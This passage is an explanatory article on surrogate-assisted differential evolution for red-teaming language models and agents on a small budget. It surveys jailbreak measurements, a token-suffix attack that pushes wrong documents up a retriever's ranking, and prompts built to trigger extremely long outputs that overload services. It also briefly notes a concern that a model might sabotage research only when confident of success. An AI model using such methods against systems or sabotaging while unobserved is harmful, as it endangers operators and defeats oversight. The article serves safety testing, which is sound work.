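# Surrogate-assisted differential evolution for finding prompts that make language models fail, on a small test budget

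## The testing problem and why each test is expensive

Surrogate-assisted differential evolution is a method for finding prompts that make a language model fail when the tester can run only a few hundred tests. It is a form of red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Differential evolution (DE) is a search procedure that keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by adding scaled differences between existing ones. The surrogate is a model that takes little compute to run and is trained on past test results to predict how risky the response to a new prompt will be. The tester can use these predictions to test the most promising prompts and skip most of the others.

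Developers use the results of safety tests to help decide whether a new model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it and what the next round of safety training should address, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). Human specialists did much of the early red-teaming by hand. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, which describes a 2023 project on biological risks, reports that this takes a lot of time and subject expertise. Automated systems now share the work, including Anthropic's Anvil, which the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 described in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Finding a working attack is only part of red-teaming, which the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a software security organisation, divides into eight phases from planning to remediation.

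The simplest automated test sends the model a fixed list of prompts and counts the failures, but the list does not adapt to what the model does. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) tested prompt optimisers, which normally rewrite prompts to improve performance on ordinary tasks, by using them to seek unsafe behaviour. They consistently raised the judged danger of responses above the baseline across several families of models, and the paper concludes that fixed prompt sets substantially underestimate the remaining risk. Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, saw no sabotage of research when they tested three Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. They named methods for optimising to find failures, while keeping the scenarios realistic, as a key next step.

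Prompt optimisation is most open to criticism for producing unrealistic prompts. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic argues that fixed prompts miss rare failures, but that prompt optimisation tends to produce very specific adversarial queries that few real users would send. Its researchers search over broad categories of query instead. A tester who optimises individual prompts can partly answer the objection by restricting the search to prompts that a real user might plausibly write. Even then, the winning prompt shows that a failure is possible but gives little idea of how often it will occur in use.

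### Red-teaming as an optimisation problem

Let x stand for a prompt and X for the set of prompts the tester is willing to try. The target model is the language model under test, or the agent built on it. Its response Y to a given prompt varies from one attempt to the next, because language models ordinarily choose their words partly at random. A judge J, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, gives each response a risk score from 0 (safe) to 1 (clear failure). The true risk of a prompt is the average of those scores over the responses it can draw:

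f(x) = E[J(x, Y)], where Y is a random response of the target model to x.

The task is to find the x in X with the highest f(x) within a budget of B runs. A run is one paid test, in which the tester sends a prompt to the target model, collects the response and has it judged.

The tester wants to maximise f(x) but can observe only noisy scores of it. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 30% of attempts at the same prompt, and the judge gives 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. The true risk is 0.3, but a single run has a 70% chance of returning 0.

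In the usual black-box setting, the tester also sees only the model's text, not its weights or the probabilities behind its words, so there is no gradient to show which change to a prompt would raise the risk. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, survey evolutionary search under these conditions. These methods keep a population of candidates, vary them and retain the better ones, using only a score for each candidate. The survey also separates two ways of comparing searches. A fixed-budget comparison measures how good a result each search reaches with the same budget, and a fixed-target comparison measures how much budget each search needs to reach a given result. The fixed-budget comparison fits this problem because the tester is limited to B runs.

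Maximising an average favours prompts that cause failures dependably over prompts that caused one by luck. Dependable failures are easier to reproduce and to fix. However, the search may produce little variety, since a single prompt can meet this objective. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) instead keeps the best prompt found for each combination of attack strategy, text encoding and prompt length. That suits a tester who wants to map many weaknesses, but a tester with little money and one specific failure in mind has more reason to concentrate the search.

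### What makes a run costly

A question with a one-paragraph answer costs very little to test. An agent costs more because it reads files or records, calls tools, looks at the results and tries again, and each step requires at least one call to the underlying model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects the measured cost of running three frontier models through five agent benchmarks as of June 2026. One pass over 500 software tasks cost between $715 and $935 on one benchmark, and the most expensive pass, over 517 tasks, cost $2,270. Across the collection, the average cost per task ranged from roughly $0.74 to $12.50. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), an earlier and broader evaluation, reports 21,730 agent runs in coding, web navigation, science and customer service for about $40,000, or an average of $1.84 each.

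Results vary randomly between runs, so tests have to be repeated, which multiplies these amounts. Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks analysed in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), has 89 tasks, and each agent attempts every task five times, so measuring one agent takes 445 runs. A red-teamer who wants a usable estimate of true risk also has to run each prompt of interest several times.

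A rule, a language model or a person then has to judge the result. The cheapest option is a rule that looks for refusal phrases. The quality-diversity study used one, and after reading 50 responses its researchers estimated that the rule had misclassified about 12%, mostly by scoring ambiguous answers as refusals. For a red-teamer, this is worse than the opposite error because it hides real failures. Language models judge more carefully but cost more. Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses one model as an "auditor" to simulate the scenario and another to score the transcript, so each test requires three models, including the one being tested. Human review costs even more. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, three annotators reviewed the agent's actions, reasoning and screenshots for each run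 that an automatic judge had flagged, and settled each label by majority vote.

Shortening each run or making fewer runs would reduce such a bill. Shi and colleagues shortened runs by training a pair of classifiers to predict from an agent's early steps whether it would eventually succeed, and stopping the run once either prediction was confident enough. This saved 13% to 26% of steps across three benchmarks, with 89% to 97% of predictions correct. The classifiers take well under a millisecond per prediction on one processor core, so a learned predictor can need very little computation compared with an agent. They also had more than 21,000 completed runs to learn from. A surrogate in red-teaming is meant to reduce the number of runs, so it has to make its prediction before the run starts, from the prompt alone, after perhaps a few dozen examples.

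### The scale of a thorough test

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how large a broad automated test becomes. Franco tested Anthropic's Claude models Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, with access only to the text they returned. Franco started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and combined them with four families of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. One family disguised the request with fixed templates and ciphers. Another reworded it persuasively, once, with no feedback from the target. In the other two, an attacker model revised its prompts based on the target's replies, and one of these could send up to 96 prompts per request (12 rounds in 8 parallel streams).

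Opus 4.8 alone faced 66,954 attempts, counting each sequence of revisions as one. A fast scorer guided the attacks and flagged apparent successes. Five judge models, each from a different company, then reviewed every flagged response, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. The panel reviewed 6,840 attempts in all, for a total of 34,200 verdicts.

Testing confirmed 1,315 harmful responses from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, which was tested against only two of the four families. The strongest attack, a tree search over candidate prompts, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises worked only 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5.

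The extra judges changed these figures considerably. The panel upheld 15.5% of the fast scorer's flags for one combination of attack and model, and 93.8% for another. The judges also disagreed with each other, with the strictest rating 20.0% of the reviewed responses harmful and the most lenient 66.5%. Short previews would not have been enough, because about a fifth of the confirmed responses opened with refusing, defensive or educational language before supplying the harmful content. Because the panel reviewed only flagged responses, it could remove false alarms but could not recover failures that the fast scorer had missed.

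Franco abandoned one planned set of attacks on Fable 5.1 because of the cost after the credits ran out. The attempts were text exchanges with a model. If each had been a $4 agent run, those against Opus 4.8 would have cost about $268,000. But successful attacks tended to succeed early. Of the tree search's 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and further steps added fewer and fewer. When failures are that easy to reach, a few dozen well-chosen prompts may find them without a surrogate. The case for a more careful search is strongest when failures are rare and runs are expensive.

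### A running example

In an invented example, a shop uses a customer-service agent that can look up orders and read the shop's refund policy. The agent should never promise a refund that the policy forbids. Each test prompt is a customer's message about a purchase that doesn't qualify for a refund, so any promise of one is a failure. The judge gives a reply 0 if it keeps to the policy, 1 if it clearly promises a refund, and a score in between if a customer could reasonably take it as a promise.

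A run costs $4. Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. *TraceBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose faults, lists 2026 prices for Claude Opus 4.6 of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, which could add up to $4 per run. Suppose the agent makes 25 model calls while handling one message, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 800 on average each time. Reading then costs $2.50 and writing costs $0.50. Four judge calls, each reading 40,000 tokens and writing 2,000, add $1.00.

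Most of the text the agent reads is repeated from earlier calls. If the provider bills that text at its cached rate of $0.50 per million tokens, the cost of the whole run falls to a little under $2. Testers should therefore measure the cost of a run before they plan around it. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that the costs reported for agents on a public leaderboard differed from standardised token-based estimates by a factor of up to 11.7.

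Plain DE with a population of 20 candidates needs 20 runs to score the first population and 20 more for each of the 50 generations that follow, a total of 1,020 runs, or $4,080. The surrogate version has a budget of 240 runs, or $960, divided as follows.

| Use of the runs | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First examples for the surrogate | 40 | $160 |
| Prompts chosen during the search | 160 | $640 |
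| Confirmation of the prompts found | 40 | $160 |
| Total | 240 | $960 |

Confirmation runs are fresh runs of prompts already believed to cause failure. The tester keeps their results out of both the search and the surrogate's training data. Plain DE would also need confirmation runs before anyone could trust its result, which would raise its total cost to $4,240.

DE works on numbers and the agent reads text, so the tester first fixes an encoding, a rule that links a list of numbers to a customer message. The tester sends the first 40 messages to the agent and trains the surrogate on their risk scores. DE then makes a large batch of new candidates, called trials. The surrogate ranks them, a step known as prescreening, and the tester runs only a few of the best. The tester then adds their scores to the training data, retrains the surrogate, and repeats the cycle until the 160 search runs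 are used up.

No published system appears to combine all of these parts. Dong and colleagues cover surrogates for expensive evolutionary searches and attacks that use DE, but as separate lines of work. The closest method in their survey, CEMMA, applies DE among other operators to jailbreaks that combine text and images, with no mention of a surrogate. *Large Language Model-Driven Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Algorithm for Expensive Optimization* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) reverses the roles by using language models to choose the surrogate and the rule for picking candidates when solving standard test problems for optimisers. The idea that 240 runs could replace 1,020 when a tester combines the parts is an inference from evidence for each part individually. It depends above all on how well the surrogate predicts the results of prompts unlike those it has seen.

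## How differential evolution makes and keeps candidates

Differential evolution generates the candidates that the surrogate ranks. Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price developed it in the mid-1990s for tasks such as designing electronic filters, where an engineer has to set many numbers at once and can measure only how well each combination performs. *Differential Evolution* (Storn and Price, 1997) describes a search for the lowest score, so a tester looking for the highest risk reverses the comparison between scores.

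Each candidate is a vector, an ordered list of D numbers. Suppose that three numbers describe a message to the refund agent: how urgent it sounds, how ambiguous it is and how heavily it cites the shop's policy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester also chooses three settings for the search:

- The population size, NP, is the number of candidates that DE keeps at any time.
- The scale factor, F, controls how far DE moves when it makes a new candidate.
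- The crossover rate, CR, controls how much of the old candidate it changes.

DE starts with NP random vectors spread over the whole space, and the tester runs each one once to score it. In each later generation, every member of the population is the parent once and competes with one new trial. Parents keep their earlier scores, so a generation takes NP runs.

### One generation, step by step

The first operation is mutation. For each parent, DE picks three other members at random, a, b and c, and combines them into a mutant:

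v = a + F(b − c)

The three have to differ from each other and from the parent, so the population needs at least four members.

Binomial crossover then mixes the mutant with the parent to make a trial. For each coordinate, DE draws a random number between 0 and 1. It takes the mutant's value if the number is no greater than CR, and the parent's value otherwise. One coordinate, chosen at random, always comes from the mutant, because otherwise the trial could be a copy of the parent and waste a run. With three coordinates, a trial takes an average of 2.8 from the mutant when CR is 0.9, and 1.2 when CR is 0.1.

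Here is one such step for the refund agent, with F = 0.5.

| Vector | Urgency | Ambiguity | Citing of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| b − c | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mutant, v = a + 0.5(b − c) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Trial | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this case, the random draws give the trial the mutant's values for urgency and citing policy, and the parent's value for ambiguity. The trial therefore represents a message that is much more urgent than the parent's and cites the policy a little less. The tester sends that message to the agent. If the judge scores the reply 0.60 and the parent's stored score is 0.20, the trial replaces the parent.

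The last operation, selection, replaces the parent with the trial if the trial scores at least as well. Storn and Price's original rule kept a trial only if it was strictly better, whereas Tanabe and Fukunaga (2020), in *Reviewing and Benchmarking Parameter Control Methods in Differential Evolution*, count a tie as a success. This matters in red-teaming because many messages are likely to score exactly 0. If ties count, the population can keep changing even among messages that score 0, until one scores higher. Either rule can also wrongly keep a trial when a single lucky run makes it look riskier than it is.

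Differential evolution compares each trial only with its own parent, so a member with a middling score can survive for many generations while others elsewhere score higher. This helps keep the population varied.

Mutation can also produce values outside the permitted range. *JADE* (Zhang and Sanderson, 2009) replaces such a value with the midpoint between the limit it crossed and the parent's value. In the example, an urgency of 1.1 would become 0.6, halfway between the limit of 1 and the parent's 0.2.

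### Why the steps shrink

DE makes its steps from differences between population members, so step size changes as the population moves. Many other evolutionary searches add random noise from a distribution fixed in advance. If urgency ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the population, the largest difference is 0.8, and with F = 0.5 the search can move urgency by up to 0.4. Once selection has narrowed the range to between 0.70 and 0.78, the largest move is 0.04. Storn and Price observed that in flat regions of the objective function, the distances between members grew quickly and carried the search across.

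The steps also adapt in direction. Suppose the agent tends to promise refunds when urgency and ambiguity rise together. The surviving messages will then lie roughly along a diagonal, and most differences between them will change both features. A low CR would lose much of this alignment by copying only one of the two changes into the trial, so Zhang and Sanderson recommend starting with a moderate to large crossover rate when variables interact.

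The same mechanism can stop the search too early. If the whole population gathers around a mediocre message, the differences between members become too small to carry any of them to a better one, a failure known as premature convergence. A single feature can also get stuck. If every surviving message has a policy score of 0.3, every difference in that feature is zero, and neither mutation nor crossover can change it again.

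A small population makes this worse because it offers fewer moves. With a fixed F, there are 19 × 18 × 17 = 5,814 ways to choose a, b and c for a given parent in a population of 20, but only 24 in a population of five. Storn and Price advise raising F, NP or both when a population converges too soon, but a larger NP requires more evaluations in every generation.

Trying to save runs can itself reduce variety among the candidates. *Enhancing SAEAs with Unevaluated Solutions* (2023) examines searches that evaluate only the most promising new candidate in each generation. In these searches, the population's variance fell and new candidates stayed within the region already searched. A tester who uses a surrogate to decide which trials to run faces the same risk.

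Storn and Price suggest setting NP to 5 to 10 times the number of variables. That gives 15 to 30 for the refund agent's three features, so the example's population of 20 is reasonable. With ten features, NP would be 50 to 100, and the first population alone would cost $200 to $400. They recommend starting with F = 0.5, and found values below 0.4 or above 1 only occasionally effective. They suggest a CR of 0.1 as a careful first choice, or 0.9 to 1.0 to see whether a quick solution is possible.

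### Greedier and self-adjusting variants

The version described so far is called DE/rand/1/bin because it uses a random base vector, one difference and binomial crossover. It does not favor the best candidate found, which makes it robust but slow. Other versions use that candidate in the mutation formula. In the table below, the parent, b, c and F are the same as before, and we assume the best message in the population is (0.8, 0.6, 0.2).

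| Mutation | Formula | Mutant in the example |
|---|---|---|
| rand/1 | a + F(b − c) | (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) |
| best/1 | best + F(b − c) | (1.0, 0.4, 0.4) |
| current-to-best/1 | parent + F(best − parent) + F(b − c) | (0.7, 0.35, 0.65) |

With best/1, every new mutant starts from the best member, so the search quickly concentrates around it. Current-to-best/1 moves each parent part of the way towards the best member and then adds a difference. Storn and Price (1995) proposed this form in their technical report *Differential Evolution*, with a separate weight for the pull towards the best, to make the search greedier on easier problems. The greedy versions often converge faster, but they lose variety sooner and are more likely to settle on a local peak. They are also more easily misled by a lucky score, because one overrated message can attract the whole population.

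Zhang and Sanderson's JADE algorithm makes the search less greedy by drawing the "best" vector at random from the top few per cent of the population. They found that 5% to 20% worked best, which would be the top one to four members in a population of 20. JADE can also use an archive of recently replaced parents to form difference vectors.

JADE also adjusts F and CR during the run. Each trial gets its own values, drawn at random around two running averages that both start at 0.5. After each generation, JADE moves the averages towards the values that produced successful trials. For F it uses a mean that favours larger values, ΣF²/ΣF, because small steps often succeed but bring little improvement. If trials with F = 0.4 and F = 0.8 succeed, this mean is 0.67, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6. With Zhang and Sanderson's learning rate of 0.1, the running average then moves from 0.50 to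 0.517.

Experiments with JADE suggest that greedy mutation and self-adjustment work best together. On 13 test functions with 30 variables, JADE without the archive found the optimum in at least 98% of runs on each function. Switching off self-adjustment but keeping the greedy mutation reduced the success rate to zero on two functions and 16% on a third. With self-adjustment but rand/1 mutation, the search failed every time on another function, which has a long, narrow valley.

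Tanabe and Fukunaga (2013) introduced SHADE in *Success-history based parameter adaptation for Differential Evolution*. It replaces JADE's single pair of averages with a memory of several pairs. For each trial, SHADE picks one pair at random and draws F and CR around those values. After each generation with successes, it overwrites one entry, taking the entries in turn, so the memory holds settings that worked at different times. L-SHADE, a later version, also shrinks the population steadily during the search. Algorithms built on SHADE have dominated the optimisation contests of the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) since 2014, according to Tanabe and Fukunaga's 2020 review.

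These successes came on long searches. The refund tester has 160 search runs, enough for eight full generations of 20. At JADE's learning rate, the starting value of 0.5 would still have 43% of the weight in the running average after eight successful updates. On functions with two to six variables, Zhang and Sanderson themselves found that no method was clearly best among the adaptive methods and classic DE. They reported that adjustment does not work efficiently over so few generations.

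The 2020 review supports this with a broader comparison, in which Tanabe and Fukunaga took 24 methods of adjusting F and CR out of their original algorithms and tested each in the same basic DE. On ten-variable functions, with JADE's form of mutation, fixed values of F = 0.5 and CR = 0.9 outperformed all 24 methods for the first 8,000 evaluations. The fixed values were also highly competitive on functions with two or three variables. SHADE did better on longer searches and in more dimensions. A tester with a few hundred runs therefore has good reason to use fixed settings. The best mutation formula is less certain, because even the early part of these tests used far more evaluations than the refund tester has.

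Another difficulty with L-SHADE is that its population shrinks according to the evaluations already spent, so a short run reaches the minimum population after only a few generations (*Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, 2026). The tester also has to set the schedule for a known total budget, as *Is Selection All You Need in Differential Evolution?* (2025) notes, and changing the budget partway through would disrupt it. *Robust Differential Evolution via Nonlinear Population Size Reduction and Adaptive Restart* (2025) proposes a version that scales the starting population to the budget, in response to evidence that methods which excel on small budgets can deteriorate sharply on large ones, and vice versa.

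### What the search needs, and what it wastes

DE only compares two candidates to see which scored higher, so it doesn't need a gradient, which a black-box test can't provide. It can also work with a judge that gives only a few distinct scores. Under rand/1, the spacing of the scores doesn't matter if their order stays the same. Trials in the same generation don't depend on each other's results, so the tester can run all 20 at once, which saves time but not money.

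In an early application of DE to neural networks, *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched for single-pixel changes that make image classifiers fail. Each candidate had five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour, and DE needed only the probability the classifier gave each label. They used 400 candidates, F = 0.5, no crossover and at most 100 generations.

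On a set of small images that included blurred and otherwise altered ones, the attack changed the label of 64% to 73% of images, depending on the network. Random search changed 16% to 50%. Su and colleagues state that both searches had the same number of evaluations but also describe the random search as 100 tries per image, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from DE. On the cleaner original images, the attack succeeded on only 23% to 35%.

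The attack needed an average of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations per image on the three networks. That is practical when a classifier answers almost instantly, but at $4 a run, 12,400 evaluations would cost $49,600. Su and colleagues also had an easier signal to use, because a classifier's probability can show gradual progress before the label changes, whereas an agent may keep giving safe replies until it fails.

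Other uses of DE have also needed many evaluations. In Storn and Price's 1997 tests, the average number needed ranged from 273, for a function of one variable, to 93,650. A smooth bowl in three variables, which they considered a very simple task, took 406, or $1,624 at the refund agent's price. They required accuracy to a millionth, far more than a red-teamer needs, but their bowl had no noise and only one low point. Modern competitions assume much larger budgets. The 2025 CEC contest allowed 300,000 evaluations per attempt at a 30-variable problem, and *RDEx-SOP* (2026), an algorithm tested under the same rules, starts with 600 candidates. Scoring those candidates once would take two and a half times the refund tester's entire budget.

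Part of this expense arises because plain DE discards a trial and its score when the trial loses to its parent. The tester has paid $4 to learn that a message is probably harmless, yet DE may produce a very similar one in the next generation. Making trials, unlike testing them, takes only a few additions and multiplications, so DE can generate thousands at almost no cost.

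## Turning prompts into numbers the search can move

Differential evolution (DE) creates trials by adding and subtracting lists of numbers. There is no obvious way to subtract one customer message from another, so the search depends heavily on how prompts are encoded. In most encodings, the search moves a vector z and a decoder g turns it into a prompt, g(z). The tester then runs that prompt, so the search maximises f(g(z)), the true risk of the resulting text. DE's formulas apply only to z, and a sensible step in z helps only if the decoder turns it into a sensible change of text.

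### Features that a language model writes out

The refund example so far uses this kind of encoding, with three numbers for urgency, ambiguity and citing of policy. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), developed partly at the carmaker BMW, is a full testing system that takes the same approach. It describes each test by its content (such as the type of venue a driver wants), its style (such as politeness or slang) and its perturbations (such as missing words or fillers like "hm"). A language model receives a list of these feature values in a template, along with some example messages, and writes one message that fits the values.

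Values with a natural order become evenly spaced numbers. For example, restaurant ratings of 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Unordered values are numbered by their position in a list, so "hospital", "bar" and "restaurant" become 0, 1 and 2, which serve only as labels. STELLAR searches with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that creates new candidates by mixing pairs of parents. It blends the parents' ordered numbers but swaps the unordered ones whole.

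Sorokin and colleagues tested six language models on unsafe requests, using eight features. They also tested two in-car navigation assistants, using 13 features with 11.7 million possible combinations. Each search had a population of 20 and ran about 1,000 tests in two or three hours. In the safety tests, between 27% and 80% of STELLAR's prompts caused a failure, depending on the model. Across all the systems, STELLAR exposed on average 2.5 times as many failures as the baseline methods, and at most 4.3 times as many.

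A follow-up by Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, repeated the comparison on newer models and added assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating. The table gives the average number of distinct failures per two-hour search for some of the systems.

| System under test | Model | STELLAR | Random search |
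|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | GPT-4o | 216.2 | 77.0 |
| Safety questions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.5 | 21.0 |
| Navigation, open-source | GPT-5 | 209.3 | 56.0 |
| Navigation, BMW | GPT-5 | 190.7 | 123.0 |
| Car control, open-source | GPT-5 | 133.1 | 40.0 |

On BMW's own car-control prototype, guided search did no better than unguided testing for two of the three models. STELLAR also found a narrower range of failures. In the safety tests, a sample of its failures covered 50% of the failure types, while an equal-sized sample from random search covered 65%. Written features evidently help guide a search on most of these systems, but each search used nearly four times the refund tester's budget, and none used DE.

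The encoding fails when the writer ignores its instructions. Two experts reviewed 50 generated navigation requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. Some combinations also make no sense, such as a type of cuisine for a car repair shop. STELLAR removes these with fixed rules and then corrects the stored numbers to match, which is useful if a surrogate will later be trained on them.

More fundamentally, the search can target only what the features describe. If the refund agent gives in when a customer mentions a bereavement, and no feature covers personal hardship, DE can find that failure only if the writer happens to add that detail.

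### Tokens treated as numbers

*DeRAG* (Wang and Yu, 2025) applies DE directly to text. It attacks a retriever, the part of a question-answering system that selects documents for a language model to read. The attack adds up to five tokens to the end of a user's query to push a chosen wrong document up the ranking.

The program first represents each token by its index in the model's vocabulary or by its embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a language model learns for it. Tokens used in similar ways have embeddings that are close together. DE combines three sequences position by position, and the program then replaces each result with the nearest real token. The output is therefore always a valid sequence of tokens, but it is often obscure and unrelated to the query.

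Wang and Yu tested 100 queries on each of four collections of 1,000 documents. Against retrievers that compare embeddings, the version with a fixed five tokens put the wrong document in the top ten for 43% to 97% of queries, averaging 361 to 1,256 search steps. A version that added tokens one at a time succeeded on 52% to 100%, averaging 496 to 3,403 steps. Random tokens succeeded on 12% to 76% but averaged only 20 to 44 steps, so the gap reflects a larger budget as well as any benefit from DE.

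The number of model calls is also unclear. Wang and Yu describe the budget as a few hundred calls, but they explain that they count every DE operation as a step. Either way, each evaluation took little compute because it only compared a query with stored documents. It also returned a graded score, as in the one-pixel attack.

Rounding to the nearest token can cancel the mutation. In Wang and Yu's worked example, DE adds half the difference between two tokens to a third, and the nearest real token to the result is the third token again. The difference therefore contributes nothing, and DE in effect replaces the parent's token with the third. The trial still beats its parent because the third token happens to suit the task better.

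When tokens are represented by their vocabulary positions, a step always lands on or near some token, but neighboring tokens, such as 1,634 and 1,635, may be unrelated. Embeddings tend to put similar tokens close together, but they make the search space much larger. Five tokens of 768 numbers each come to 3,840 variables, so Storn and Price's rule of 5 to 10 candidates per variable would require a population of at least 19,200.

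### A short vector behind the whole prompt

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, kept the embeddings but controlled them all with a few numbers. They were looking for prompts that make a model generate extremely long responses, which can overload the service that runs it. Their vector z has 20 numbers and controls a prompt of 20 tokens:

E = Az

Here A is a large matrix of random numbers, fixed at the start, and E holds a list of numbers as long as a token embedding for each token position. The program finds the token with the nearest embedding at each position, joins the tokens into a prompt and sends it to the target model. The token embeddings come from a second, openly available model, which Li and colleagues call a "surrogate", although it only supplies embeddings and does not predict risk.

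The search uses CMA-ES, which samples vectors from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts that distribution towards the samples that scored best. With budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 generated tokens and responses capped at 4,096 tokens, it had a consistent advantage on seven of the eight models. Results got worse when the prompt grew beyond 20 tokens or the vector became much larger, because the same budget had to cover more possibilities.

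Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a similar mapping to estimate how probable such behaviour is. Their system, RareTrap, uses 200 numbers to control 40 tokens, and adjusts the projection so that its outputs have the same centre and spread as real token embeddings. It then estimates the share of random vectors whose prompts draw a response of at least 20,000 tokens:

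1. RareTrap runs the prompts from 200 random vectors. If at least 20 reach the threshold, it reports that share and stops.
2. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000 and keeps the tenth with the longest responses. The shortest of these sets an intermediate threshold.
3. It makes small random moves from the vectors it kept, accepting only those that stay above the intermediate threshold, until it has a new set of 1,000.
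4. It repeats the last two steps until at least a tenth of a set reaches 20,000 tokens.

Each intermediate threshold multiplies the probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, RareTrap passed thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 runs. With the same number of runs, plain random sampling would produce only about one response that long on average.

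The estimates for ten open-weight models ranged from 0.13% to 100% with the same embedding table for every target. They also depended heavily on the table. For GPT-OSS-20B, the estimate was 30.5% with the model's own embeddings and 1.8% with those of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore use the figures to compare models under controlled conditions, not to estimate how often users will encounter the problem.

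In another test, they isolated the effect of the mapping by decoding the same 100 latent vectors with ThinkTrap's plain random projection and with their own adjusted one. For Qwen3.5-9B, the median response was 2,369 tokens with the plain projection and 20,003 tokens, the cap, with the adjusted one, a more than eightfold difference before any search began.

Random projections produce strings that no customer would send. RareTrap's prompts consist almost entirely of rare characters from several scripts, because the method chooses each token without regard to its neighbours. That may be acceptable for finding ways to overload a service, but it is useless for finding plausible messages that make an agent promise a refund.

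### A decoder that has learned language

*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random projection with a diffusion language model, which starts from random numbers and refines them in stages until they represent a text. The starting numbers serve as z, and the search methods of ThinkTrap and RareTrap are unchanged. The model uses 16 numbers per token, so z is much longer, with 240 numbers for ThinkTrap's prompts and 752 for RareTrap's.

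The prompts became far more like ordinary text. Al-Lawati and colleagues measured this by perplexity per character, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting each character was, on average, as hard as choosing between four equally likely characters. Among RareTrap prompts that triggered very long responses, typical perplexity fell from 10³–10⁷ to 3–5. For ThinkTrap it fell from 20–28 to 4.3–5.4. Real user prompts had a perplexity of 1.9.

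The estimated probability of a 20,000-token response changed too, and not always in the same direction.

| Target model | Random mapping | Diffusion mapping |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 9.0% | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 0.37% |

Several of these estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked about 40 times less likely than GPT-5.4 to produce an extremely long response under the random mapping, but the two were within a factor of 1.6 under the diffusion mapping. The random-mapping figures come from a single published run per model, but the three diffusion runs varied by less than a factor of 1.5 on seven of the ten targets, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. A risk estimate from any of these searches therefore depends on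 both the model and the mapping.

Low perplexity does not make a prompt realistic. The diffusion model's texts are recognisably English but full of invented names and broken sentences, and few resemble a request. A filter that wrongly flagged only 1% of real prompts still caught 68% of the generated texts. A refund tester would also need a way to keep the decoder on the subject of refunds, since Al-Lawati and colleagues generated text with no topic.

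### Differences written in words

EvoPrompt, a prompt optimiser that Guo, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, evolves prompts without turning them into vectors. Its DE version instructs a language model to imitate mutation and crossover. The model compares two prompts from the population and lists the parts that differ. It rewrites those parts, works them into the best prompt found so far, and mixes the result with the parent prompt. The program scores the new prompt and keeps it if it beats the parent, as in ordinary DE.

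The method's inputs and output are all text, so nothing needs rounding and every trial should read naturally. Guo and colleagues designed it to improve performance on ordinary tasks, not to find failures. In their experiments, changing only the parts that differed between the two prompts worked better than letting the model rewrite both freely, which suggests that the comparison itself was useful.

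EvoPrompt has no equivalent of the scale factor F. A tester can ask the language model for a smaller change but can't set its size, and the model may change other things too. It may also refuse to write a prompt that looks harmful. Writing each trial prompt takes a model call, so the compute needed to make thousands of them is no longer negligible.

### What the decoder does to the surrogate's data

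A surrogate usually assumes that similar inputs have similar risk scores. Decoders can break this assumption in three ways.

**Rounding creates flat regions.** Eshra and colleagues point out that choosing the nearest token makes the score constant across regions of latent space, with sudden changes at the borders. They also prove that these regions are convex, so if two vectors decode to the same tokens, every vector on the line between them does too.

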